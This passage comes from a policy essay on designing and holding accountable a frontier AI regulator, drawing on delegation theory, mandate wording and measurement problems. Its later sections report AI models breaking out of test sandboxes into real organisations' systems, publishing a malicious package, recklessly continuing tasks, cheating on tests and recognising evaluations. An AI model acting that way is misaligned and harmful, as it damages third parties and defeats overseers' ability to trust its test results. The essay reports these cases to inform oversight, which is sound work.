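| Elected official, if voters are likely enough to learn the truth in time | 1.8 |

If voters get no feedback on a policy before the election, the elected official at first does what is popular, so the public gains nothing from her knowledge. Even an official who does not share the public's interests chooses the right policy when feedback is fast, because voters would otherwise find out and remove her. If she values staying in office three times as much as getting her way, she does so once the chance that voters learn the truth before the election exceeds one third.

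Slow feedback therefore favours the judge. This conflicts with Tucker's monitoring condition, under which a task that nobody can monitor should stay with politicians. The models differ because their officials have different motives. Maskin and Tirole's judge does what she thinks is right whether or not anyone is watching, so she scores 1.6 however little voters learn. Tucker's official, like Alesina and Tabellini's bureaucrat, keeps to the goal because other people will judge the results, and that incentive disappears when they cannot.

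The conflict is smaller when feedback is slow but eventually clear. An official with a long term may resist an unpopular mistake today because she expects her peers to recognise in ten years that it was a mistake. If the evidence never becomes clear, the public has to rely on her character. In the example, if only 55% of officials shared the public's interests, the judge would make 1.1 right decisions on average, and a referendum would do better. Anyone who argues for an independent AI agency because feedback is slow must therefore explain why its appointment process would pick the right people.

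The model's other variables do not settle the question for AI either. Maskin and Tirole favour unelected officials when voters know little about an issue and the answer takes a lot of work to find, because a politician who intends to follow public opinion has little reason to do that work. Much of AI testing fits this description. But they also argue that elected officials should make the most important decisions, because a politician facing a historic choice may care more about her legacy than about the next election, and her choice shows voters what kind of person she is. Whether to accept some risk of a catastrophe is surely such a decision. They also favour unelected officials where a majority might harm a minority, but that argument is weaker here because an AI catastrophe could harm the majority too.

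Even where unelected officials should decide, Maskin and Tirole would give them less discretion than elected ones, because voters who learn that a decision was bad cannot remove the unelected official who made it. Where faster feedback is possible, it may be the better remedy. In the model in their later paper, *Pandering and Pork-Barrel Politics*, elected officials run larger deficits than unaccountable ones if voters cannot see how spending affects the deficit, but may show more discipline if voters can. Published safety tests might similarly make ministers more careful about AI risk.

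### What politicians choose to delegate

Politicians usually decide for themselves which tasks to delegate. The second part of *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2008) finds that the division they prefer generally differs from the one that is best for society. In *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005), Alesina and Tabellini explain why. If a politician keeps a task that voters would rather give to an official, voters gain nothing by replacing him with a challenger who would keep it too. He can therefore delegate tasks that take effort and keep those that bring him money or favours. He also keeps redistribution, which helps him build a winning coalition.

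Politicians have a further motive to delegate risky tasks. Cautious voters punish bad luck more harshly than they reward good luck, so politicians benefit when someone else takes the blame. But a politician who keeps a risky task can also get away with less effort, which is a reason to keep it. For frontier AI, fear of blame for a catastrophe could lead a government to delegate the decision about acceptable risk, which Tucker, and Maskin and Tirole, would leave to elected officials. In Alesina and Tabellini's model, politicians keep control of policies such as trade, where rival industries bid for protection, and are more willing to delegate the regulation of a single industry with a strong lobby. Ministers might therefore prefer to keep control of frontier AI if several companies were competing for political favours.

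Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *Delegating Powers*, give a more favourable account. In their model, legislators compare the political consequences of writing the details themselves with those of leaving them to the executive, and sometimes the result is good policy. Their leading case is the closure of American military bases. Members of Congress protected bases in their own districts and feared that the Defense Department would target bases in its political opponents' districts. In 1988 they created a commission whose list of closures the defense secretary and Congress had to accept or reject as a whole. It recommended closing 86 bases, and the House voted overwhelmingly against blocking the list. This round and three later ones saved an estimated $5.6 billion a year. Politics still affected the design, since Congress required savings to exceed costs within six years, which protected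 some bases that were expensive to clean up.

Epstein and O'Halloran also examined 257 important laws passed after the Second World War. Congress delegated the most in laws from its armed services committee and among the least in those from its tax committee. Frontier AI shares features with both fields, since it involves technical security questions but may also create large gains and losses for particular groups. The pattern shows what Congress has been willing to delegate, which is only indirect evidence of what it should delegate.

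Legislators who delegate also risk slippage. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers* (1999), Epstein and O'Halloran describe how an agency can move policy away from what Congress intended as long as the House, the Senate and the president cannot all agree to reverse it. If the three disagreed strongly about AI, officials would have a great deal of room to do this. Legislators can avoid constant monitoring by waiting for affected groups to complain, which political scientists call "fire alarm" oversight. This could mislead them about AI, because developers would notice at once if the agency were too strict, but the public might not know if it were too lax.

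### Elected and appointed regulators

Some American states elect their utility commissioners and others appoint them, which provides some evidence on how accountability changes a regulator's decisions. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that appointment helps the industry. Voters choosing a governor or legislator consider many issues and rarely put electricity prices first, so a party loses few votes by favouring utility companies. In an election for the regulator alone, prices are the main issue, and each side has reason to run a candidate who favours consumers.

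The evidence supports them on prices. Besley (2002), summarizing this research, reports that electricity cost households about $60 less a year, in 1992 prices, in states with elected regulators. The comparison covered 40 states that kept the same selection method from 1960 to 1997. Elected regulators were also less likely to let companies pass on higher costs, but their states had more power cuts, possibly because companies that earned less also invested less. States did not choose their method at random, so other differences between them may explain part of these results. Earlier studies, which mostly lacked such long runs of data, found little effect on bills.

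Besley considers the lower bills a benefit to consumers, with drawbacks that are harder to measure. Alesina and Tabellini cite the same finding as a possible sign of short-sightedness, since voters notice a lower bill immediately and poor investment only later. Frontier AI safety is more like the reliability of the electricity supply than its price. An elected AI regulator might please voters with early access to useful models and give too little weight to the risk of a rare disaster.

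The models also reach different conclusions about capture, but they describe different kinds of regulator. Alesina and Tabellini assume bureaucrats who are independent of politicians, and expect lobbies to have less influence over them than over politicians. Besley and Coate assume appointed regulators who carry out the policy of the politicians who chose them, and find that these regulators favor industry more than elected ones do. An AI agency under a minister would be closer to Besley and Coate's case, and companies could influence it through the governing party. How much they gained would depend on whether voters cared enough about AI to punish that party at a general election.

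## Whether frontier AI safety can be written as one clear objective

Concern for their reputation can keep officials to their mission only if outsiders understand the mission and can judge officials by it. Most people can agree that AI should be safe, but "safe" could mean several different things as an instruction to a regulator.

### Purpose, objective and standard

A purpose is what a law is for, such as making AI safe. An objective is a result that an agency can reach or miss, such as keeping the chance of a given disaster below a given level. A standard is a requirement on a company, such as testing every new model for its ability to help make a pathogen, and an inspector can check whether the company meets it. (Tucker follows lawyers in using "standard" for a loosely worded rule, but here it has its everyday meaning.)

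In road safety, the purpose is safe travel, a government's objective might be to halve deaths in ten years, and the rule for drivers is a speed limit. Deaths could rise even if every driver obeyed the limit, because the limit was too high or because the main cause was bad junctions.

Tucker's criteria concern the objective, but much of the American debate about AI concerns standards. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations asked Congress to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors check developers' safety claims and evaluate their practices against relevant standards. Whoever writes those standards has to know how much safety the standards should achieve. If the statute does not specify this, the officials who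 write the standards will decide it.

### What vague mandates leave open

Many mandates in American law are more specific than a purpose but less specific than an objective. Tucker quotes the EPA's instruction to limit air pollutants to levels "requisite to protect the public health" with an "adequate margin of safety". This is more definite than "make AI safe", because it identifies what the agency should control and whose interests it should protect. But if a pollutant does some harm at every concentration, no limit above zero protects everybody. The EPA then has to decide how much illness an "adequate" margin allows.

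The SEC's three goals are unranked, so its officials would have to choose between them even if each were perfectly clear. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has a similar problem. Its overall objective is that financial markets function well, and under this it must protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition. Tucker points out that the law sets no standard for these three goals and no weights for trading one off against another.

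Anyone can compare a central bank's inflation target with the published inflation rate. The bank still has to weigh inflation against unemployment, but the target limits how far it can act on its own views. An equally clear AI mandate would have to define the harm, set a tolerable level of risk, and rank any other goals the agency must pursue.

### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a long definition of the harm but no level. As Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, summarise it, the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents. Article 3 of the Act defines systemic risk in one sentence, and almost every phrase in it needs interpretation:

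- "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. On a literal reading, a model could fall outside the definition once its rivals overtook it, although it was as dangerous as before.
- "having a significant impact on the Union market". The definition gives no figure for "significant". A disaster confined to another continent might not count.
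- "due to their reach". The word "or" separates this phrase from the one about negative effects, so a model might qualify because very many people use it, before anyone has identified a particular harm.
- "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". This leaves out dangers that nobody could have foreseen, and AI researchers disagree about which dangers are foreseeable.
- "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". The definition does not rank these interests. Privacy is a fundamental right in EU law, so a developer that scans users' conversations for signs of weapons work protects one interest at the expense of another.
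- "propagated at scale across the value chain". The value chain runs from the developer through the companies that build products on the model to their customers. The phrase fits a flaw copied into thousands of products better than it fits a model that escapes control inside its developer's own laboratory.

The definition helps developers and officials decide which dangers to look for. But a developer that cut a risk by a tenth would have mitigated it, and officials have to judge for themselves whether a tenth is enough, because neither the definition nor the word "mitigate" specifies how large the reduction must be.

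Governments seem to agree more easily on procedures than on dangers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that the frameworks take largely similar approaches to governance, with common elements such as risk assessment and public disclosure, but differ in what they govern.

### Three possible mandates

A legislature could try to do better by writing the objective as a general duty, a number or a list of safeguards. The wording below is only illustrative.

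| Mandate | Clarity | Completeness | Who makes the remaining value choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Ensure that developers take reasonable care to prevent serious harm from frontier models." | Low | High | The agency and the courts |
| "Keep the probability that frontier models cause a catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 a year." | High at first sight | Low | The legislature sets the level, and the agency decides how to estimate and share out the risk |
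| "Ensure that every developer has the safeguards specified for its model's hazard level." | High for companies | Depends on the list | Whoever writes the list |

Congress has considered something like the general duty. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models. A broad duty covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with broad principles for this reason, and because safety practices are immature and regulators know less than developers. They want close oversight from the start and expect the rules to become more specific over time.

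A statute could impose a broad duty on developers and still give the agency the precise objective Tucker wants. If it used the same vague words for both, nobody could show that the agency had failed.

The numerical cap resembles an inflation target, but it leaves officials much to decide, including whether it applies to each model or to all models together. Suppose twenty models each carry a yearly catastrophe risk of 1 in 10,000 and the risks are independent. The chance that at least one causes a catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.9999²⁰, or about 1 in 500. If the 1 in 10,000 cap covers all twenty together, each can have a risk of only about 1 in 200,000 on average. Officials would have to divide this allowance among competing companies, and divide it again whenever a new company arrived.

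The cap would also need a rule for uncertainty. If testers put the risk at 1 in 20,000 but cannot exclude 1 in 500, the model passes if the agency uses the best estimate and fails if the agency must be confident that the risk is below the cap. It is also unclear whether anyone could observe such a probability. The cap would treat a disaster that killed a few thousand people the same as one that ended civilisation, if both met the statute's threshold for a catastrophe. But the legislature would at least have made the most important choice itself, how much risk to accept, and voters could hold their representatives responsible for it. A constant yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to about 1 in 200 over fifty years, and a risk of 1 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 20.

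The list of safeguards is the easiest mandate for a company to follow, and inspectors could check compliance without estimating any probabilities. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required protections, modelled on American categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels for laboratories. ARI's 2026 blueprint for federal law would hold each developer's safety plan to minimum federal standards that "define adequacy".

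However, a model may pose a danger for which the list has no safeguard, and Schuett and colleagues warn that specific rules go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Under the hazard-level proposal, federal agencies would write both the levels and the protections. Legislators could then see whether officials had enforced the list, but they would have no standard of their own for judging whether it was strict enough.

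### Goals that collide with safety

Two American proposals from 2026 start from similar dangers and disagree about what should happen when safety gets in the way of something else.

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, comes close to ranking its goals. Its "primary goal" is to mitigate the most severe risks, which include cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, and recursive self-improvement (AI that speeds up the development of AI). Its other goals are to protect innovation, promote transparency and keep America's lead in computing power. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release, but it could only recommend changes. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that the requirement would therefore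 bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to carry it out.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles in October. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) lists nearly the same dangers as OpenAI's plan. But under her principles, developers should not release a covered model until an independent audit has confirmed that it meets federal standards. If the checks ran three weeks late, the developer could release the model on schedule under OpenAI's plan but not under Cantwell's. OpenAI has an obvious commercial interest in which rule is chosen, but a legislator without one could also worry that an understaffed agency would delay useful models for months.

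Cantwell wants special standards for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, both to reduce catastrophic misuse and to speed up American leadership in open-source AI. Her principles also cover children, workers and human oversight of consequential decisions. In March, according to AI & Tech Brief's *Cantwell signals openness on AI framework* (2026), she called for a federal standard that sustains innovation while assuring people that AI is safe, reliable, respectful of their work and no threat to national security. It is reasonable for a senator to want all of these things, but an official deciding whether to approve a model needs to know which goals take priority when they conflict.

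Openness, for example, can conflict with safety. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, nobody can recall them, so a dangerous ability that testers missed stays in circulation. But published weights let independent researchers find faults and let small companies build products without depending on a large one. Privacy also conflicts with safety, because a developer may have to monitor many innocent conversations to catch a user who is planning an attack.

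National security can be a reason for caution and for secrecy. According to the Center for American Progress, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in the summer of 2026 at the government's request. The administration cleared a broad launch in July. In August, the government completed a voluntary framework for testing such models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the framework secret may stop attackers from learning what the tests look for, but it also prevents the public from judging whether the tests are good.

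Competition with China makes the meaning of safety uncertain. A strict American rule might reduce the risk from American models but increase the total risk, if it allowed less careful developers abroad to take the lead. OpenAI partly adopts this argument when it calls the lead in computing power a safety strategy as well as an economic one. An agency could therefore cite safety either to approve a risky model or to refuse it, depending on whether it accepted the argument.

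### What a ranking would require

Suppose Congress modeled an AI agency's mandate on the Bank of England's, ranking safety first and innovation second. Once the Bank expects inflation to stay at 2%, it can attend to jobs and growth. But an agency told to make AI as safe as possible would never reach that point, because another month of testing will nearly always make a model slightly safer. An official who took the ranking literally would never approve anything. A strict ranking works only if developers can fully satisfy the top goal, so the mandate would still need to specify a number or a hazard level.

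With such a level in place, the rest of the ranking is easier to write. The statute could require officials to keep risk below the level and, within that limit, to interfere as little as possible with innovation, privacy and open publication. It would also have to settle whether officials may count the risk from foreign models when they decide about a domestic one. That judgement depends on foreign policy, so there is a good case for reserving it to a minister who can publicly override the agency.

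Some goals could go to other bodies. Tucker would give one agency several missions only if they are closely intertwined and it can be expected to do them better together. He would then give each mission its own committee, with most members serving on no other, so that officials do not neglect a less publicized mission for one in the news. Protecting children from chatbots and preventing biological attacks would probably not qualify to share an agency. *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (Roll Call, 2026) cites a committee aide as saying that Cantwell's framework might become more than one bill, which would make it easier to separate these two goals.

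### The case for a clear mandate, and the reply

Supporters of a clear mandate can point out that nobody has to define safety in general. OpenAI and Cantwell already agree on most of the severe dangers. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published policies for keeping such risks "at an acceptable level", so the companies must have some idea of what is acceptable. Regulators of nuclear plants and laboratories routinely work with hazard levels. Congress could name the dangers and require the commerce secretary to publish the hazard levels and their safeguards each year, much as British ministers set a numerical target for price stability. An independent agency would then have the narrow objective of ensuring that no developer runs a model without the safeguards for its hazard level, and outsiders could follow whether the agency was meeting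 it.

Drafters tend to make a mandate look clear by moving the hard choice elsewhere. For example, the original July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require very large developers to hire private verifiers, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess whether they achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) calls this the benchmark for the verifiers' work. The bill defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

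Suppose a model is expected to bring benefits worth $200 billion but could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. A verifier who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% calculates an expected loss of $100 billion and passes the model, while one who puts it at 5% calculates a loss of $500 billion and fails it. The bill gives no figure that would settle their disagreement, and each verifier proposes its own benchmarks and methods when it applies for a licence. Before granting the licence, an official must find those methods adequate to ensure acceptable mitigation, so the official has to apply the same undefined test.

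Even verifiers who agreed on the figures would be applying a questionable value judgement. Under this definition, a model that is twice as useful can be twice as dangerous and still pass. A model could also pass because its benefits exceeded its remaining risk, even if a cheap extra safeguard would have halved that risk.

This does not prove that every clear mandate hides a choice this way. Congress could write hazard levels into law, or vote on the ones the secretary proposed. The main obstacle is political, because a legislator who votes for a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 accepts some chance of a disaster, and opponents will quote the figure if the disaster happens. A requirement to weigh benefits against risks gives opponents no such figure to quote.

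The bills before Congress in December 2026 also leave a good deal to officials. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, while the draft SAFE AI Act would have the government set them and would let the commerce secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The SAFE draft would also let CAISI make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. That is a decision about the pace of AI development, which OpenAI's blueprint would leave to democratic processes. However, both bills, like Senator Adam Schiff's rival MONITOR Act, place the regulator inside the Commerce Department, so an elected president would answer for its choices. The same wording would be much harder to defend if Congress later made the regulator independent without first deciding how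 much risk is acceptable.

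## Whether anyone can tell if an AI regulator is succeeding

Even if Congress decided how much AI risk is acceptable, legislators would still need to find out whether the regulator was keeping risk below that level. Unlike a central bank with an inflation target, an AI regulator could miss its goal for decades before anyone noticed.

### What quiet years show

Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 2% under a poor regulator and 0.5% under a good one, and an observer initially thinks the country is equally likely to have either. A year passes without a catastrophe 98% of the time under the poor regulator and 99.5% under the good one. Each year without a catastrophe therefore multiplies the odds that the regulator is good by 0.995 / 0.98, or about 1.015. Ten such years multiply the odds by about 1.16, which raises the observer's confidence from 50% to about 54%. It takes about 197 such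 years to multiply the odds by 20, which raises confidence to about 95%.

The evidence is this weak because even the poor regulator has an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, against 95% for the good one. The problem is worse when disasters are rarer. If the yearly risk were 0.1% under the poor regulator and 0.01% under the good one, a tenfold difference, it would take more than 3,300 quiet years to multiply the odds that the regulator is good by 20. A catastrophe is stronger evidence than a quiet year, but it is still not conclusive. In the first example, a catastrophe in the first year would lower the observer's confidence that the regulator is good from 50% to 20%.

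These figures assume that the risk stays constant and depends only on the regulator. In practice, models change every year, so a decade without a catastrophe from old models is poor evidence about new ones, and developers may be careful for their own reasons. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would end its proposed federal rules after nine years unless Congress renewed them. If those years passed without a catastrophe, supporters would probably credit the rules and opponents would say the danger had been exaggerated, but there would be little evidence to decide between them.

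### Outcomes, outputs and processes

The political scientist James Q. Wilson sorted government agencies by what outsiders can observe. An agency's outputs are the work it does, and its outcomes are the effects of that work on society. Tavich (2017), in *New Zealand Productivity Commission Internship*, applied his four types to the tasks of a welfare ministry:

| Type | Can outsiders observe outputs? | Can they observe outcomes? | Example from the ministry |
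|---|---|---|---|
| Production | Yes | Yes | Paying income support to older people |
| Procedural | Yes | No | Policy advice |
| Craft | No | Yes | Helping people into work |
| Coping | No | No | Care and protection by social workers |

An AI regulator would be mainly procedural. Outsiders could count the models it tested and the releases it delayed, but not the catastrophes it prevented. Some of its work would be coping, such as when an inspector privately persuades a developer to drop a risky plan. Testing is closer to production, because other scientists can later check whether the results were right. Wilson said to use the typology "with caution", and Tavich found that a single job can include tasks of different types. A legislature might therefore find some of an AI agency's work easy to monitor and some nearly impossible.

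Wilson also thought that career officials would run an agency better if its outcomes were observable, and political appointees if they were not. Resh and Cho (2019), in *Revisiting James Q. Wilson's Bureaucracy*, tested this on US federal agencies. They coded more than 20,000 objectives from the agencies' performance reports for 2000 to 2012 by whether success depended on the agency's own work or on outside factors. Agencies with observable outcomes performed worse when their leadership was more politicised. This is a reason to keep politicians away from work with observable outcomes, but only a small part of an AI regulator's work would be of that kind.

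Outsiders can also examine an agency's processes, including who ran a test, how much access the testers had to the model and whether anyone repeated the work. Any measure used in place of the missing outcomes has to track the danger, and keep tracking it after companies and officials learn they will be judged by it.

### Capability tests

The most direct substitute is a test of what models can do. Many of these tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. A benchmark can't distinguish between the best models once they all score about the same. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 60 widely used text benchmarks. It compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores with the gap that chance alone might produce, and converted the result into a saturation index from 0 to 1, where a higher value means the top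 models are harder to tell apart. On a test with 10,000 questions, scores of 90% and 88% give an index of 0.82, while 90% and 80% give 0.02.

Akhtar and colleagues found that nearly half the benchmarks were saturated. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in AI testing, gives the count as 29 of 60, with 14 in the highest category. Saturation was somewhat more common among benchmarks over five years old than among those under two (54.5% against 42.9%), but the difference was not statistically significant. The categories are rough. Changing the index's settings moved at least half the benchmarks to a different category, usually a neighbouring one, although their ranking stayed much the same.

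These benchmarks mostly cover skills such as reasoning and coding, but a test for dangerous abilities can saturate in the same way. A saturated test could still show that a model had passed a threshold, but not how far past, or whether this year's models were more dangerous than last year's. Officials would then need a harder test, whose scores would not be comparable with the old ones. A central bank would have similar trouble if statisticians had to invent a new price index every year.

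Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models rated the test as more test-like 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, did so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older ones. But the study asked the models directly, so it measured whether they can recognise a test, not whether they notice one without being asked or change their behaviour when they do.

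Evidence about behaviour is less clear. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled robots, including on hazardous tasks. One open model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. Yet suspicion did not seem to affect outcomes systematically. In one run, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the correct response, then carried out the task anyway. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) examined 37 open models and concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they measure. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also caught models cheating in its tests, and treats the rates it detected as lower bounds.

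If permission to release a model depended on a test, developers would have reason to train models on similar tasks, and scores could improve more than safety did. Even a real improvement can be hard to interpret. In December 2025, the UK government reported that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between model generations, about a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable. A regulator judged by that measure could claim a great success even though a skilled attacker might still get through if given a day.

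### Incidents and near misses

Near misses happen more often than catastrophes, so people can learn from them faster. Suppose they are a hundred times as common as the catastrophes in the first example, averaging two a year under the poor regulator and one every two years under the good one. If they occur independently, the chance of seeing none in two years is e⁻⁴ under the poor regulator and e⁻¹ under the good one. Two years without a near miss would therefore multiply the odds that the regulator is good by e³, or about 20. The same change in the odds took 197 years using catastrophes alone. However, this works only if people notice and report near misses.

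In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents that they had been slow to notice. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that on July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one exercise, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

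The number of known incidents then rose because Anthropic searched harder. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found runs that its first search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January. It widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), government testers at AISI also reported in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of their tests. In that case, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

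Anthropic also changed its account of what had gone wrong. In July it considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. By September it had concluded that the models were also at fault, because they had pursued their task recklessly and interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Anyone keeping official statistics would have had to reclassify the incidents within two months. Without the transcripts, outsiders could not have judged whether the models were at fault.

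A count of incidents therefore depends on how hard people look as well as on how safe the models are. If legislators judged a regulator by a low count, it would have a reason to look less hard. Companies that expected punishment for every report would report fewer incidents. To avoid this, ARI's plan for disclosures about automated AI research rules out penalties based only on a truthful disclosure. Legislators could also ask how long incidents went unnoticed and who found them. Anthropic's fourth incident went unnoticed for more than six months.

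### Audits and forecasts

An audit examines the company as well as its models. ARI separates compliance checks, which test whether a developer follows its own published safety plan, from adequacy checks, which test whether the plan meets federal minimum standards. A developer with a weak plan could pass every compliance check. ARI would eventually let accredited private auditors do some of the compliance work, but it would leave adequacy decisions to the government because those decisions shape future policy.

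A high pass rate might mean that companies are careful or that auditors are lenient. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare AI companies paying for their own evaluation with credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid the agencies that rated them. ARI's plan would pass auditors' fees through a fund run by the regulator. In the plan's final phase, the developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign another, and a marked difference between their findings would trigger a review. These rules would make it harder to buy a good result, but two auditors who rely on the same faulty tests will make the same mistake. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews, examines how audits and incident investigations could become less reliable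 as AI advances.

Forecasts can at least estimate the right quantity, the chance of a catastrophe. An agency could ask a panel to estimate that chance with and without a proposed rule, and treat the difference as the rule's benefit. But the forecasters are as hard to check as the regulator. If one puts the yearly risk at 0.5% and another at 2%, it again takes 197 years without a catastrophe for the evidence to favour the first by 20 to 1. Forecasters can build a record on questions answered within months, such as when a model will pass a certain test, but skill at those questions may not carry over to forecasting rare disasters. An agency whose reputation depended on low forecasts would also be tempted to choose optimistic forecasters. Forecasts therefore seem more useful for choosing between rules than for grading the regulator.

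### How measured work crowds out the rest

Even an accurate measure can do harm if it covers only part of an official's job. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) illustrates this with the American dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to drill students on tested material and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. One teacher in South Carolina gave her students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own rating.

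In their model, a worker divides his time between two equally tiring tasks. He will willingly work a certain number of hours, even for a fixed wage. His employer can measure the results of only one task, and the job is worthless if the worker neglects the other.

Suppose a job has two tasks, only one of which is measured, and its value is the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. A worker on a fixed wage willingly works 40 hours and does not mind how he divides them. If his employer asks him to divide them equally, the job is worth 20 × 20 = 400. If the employer then adds a bonus for the measured task, only hours on that task earn extra money, so the worker spends all his time on it. He may work longer, say 45 hours, but the job is now worth 45 × 0 = 0. The employer does best to pay no bonus, even if the measurement is perfectly accurate.

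This result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's time. If work on the measured task made the other one easier, a bonus could help with both.

For officials, reputation works like the bonus, and they can earn it only for work that people see. People can see how many models an agency tests and how quickly, but they can't easily see how hard it looked for dangers that no existing test covers. OpenAI's blueprint would make speed even more conspicuous, because a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline.

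The 2026 incidents show how much the less visible work can matter. Anthropic regularly ran cybersecurity tests before releasing models, but its pre-release audits gave no warning of such serious misbehaviour. It had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within the permitted limits. A score on the existing tests would not have revealed this gap, though nothing suggests that a bonus caused it.

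Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest dividing tasks between workers by how easily the employer can measure them. One worker does the measurable tasks under strong incentives, and another does the rest under weak incentives. A legislature could likewise have one office run routine tests and assess it by its figures, while a second office looked for unfamiliar dangers. But bonuses and public reputation would do little to motivate the second office's officials, who would have to rely on their own convictions, like the judge in Maskin and Tirole's model.

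### Instruments and outside experts

Tucker would also want good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. A ban on releasing a model can keep it from the public, but the developer may already be using it internally. ARI believes there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous thresholds in internal use before their public release. For the ban to help, officials must also be able to tell which models to block.

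The evidence is better for some required safeguards. The Claude models in the 2026 incidents were running without the cybersecurity filters that Anthropic puts on its released models. Anthropic later found that the filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main incidents, and that a separate filter for autonomous work would have blocked two of them. Anthropic ran this check itself, on cases it already knew about, but the result is a reason to think that a rule requiring such filters would prevent some harm.

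Tests of a model's own conduct are harder to rely on. In a simulated version of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about what this apparent improvement implies for the real world, because the newer models took the action only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

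Outside experts must be able to judge all this evidence. Nguyen and colleagues, two of whom held senior AI posts in the US government, write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that expertise has increasingly moved to private companies. Outsiders see a model only at the company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement and one release at a time. ARI likewise finds no healthy market of independent verifiers today. It is more hopeful about government examiners, whom it expects to run short of time before skill.

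Some outside experts exist. *EvalDetectBench* came from researchers at a university, a research programme and AISI. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate the 2026 incidents for an initial eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and staff. The review was useful before it began, since Anthropic found the fourth incident while preparing for it. But the investigation depends on Anthropic's agreement, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

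Frontier AI therefore has more experts than the two in Tucker's imaginary field, but many of them work for the companies under review, and the others depend on those companies for access. Legislators can fix part of this by giving qualified outsiders a right to examine models and records. Building up a supply of independent evaluators takes longer. Nguyen and colleagues recommend scholarships in return for public service, stable careers in evaluation, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that evaluators do not treat the work as a step towards a job with a developer.

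### Monitoring the process instead

Defenders of an AI agency can reply that people often judge officials by how they work when nobody can see the results. Financial regulators, who also cannot observe the crises they prevent, use stress tests and resilience standards. Nguyen and colleagues want an AI standards body to certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one model at one moment soon goes out of date. They also want the body to say openly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

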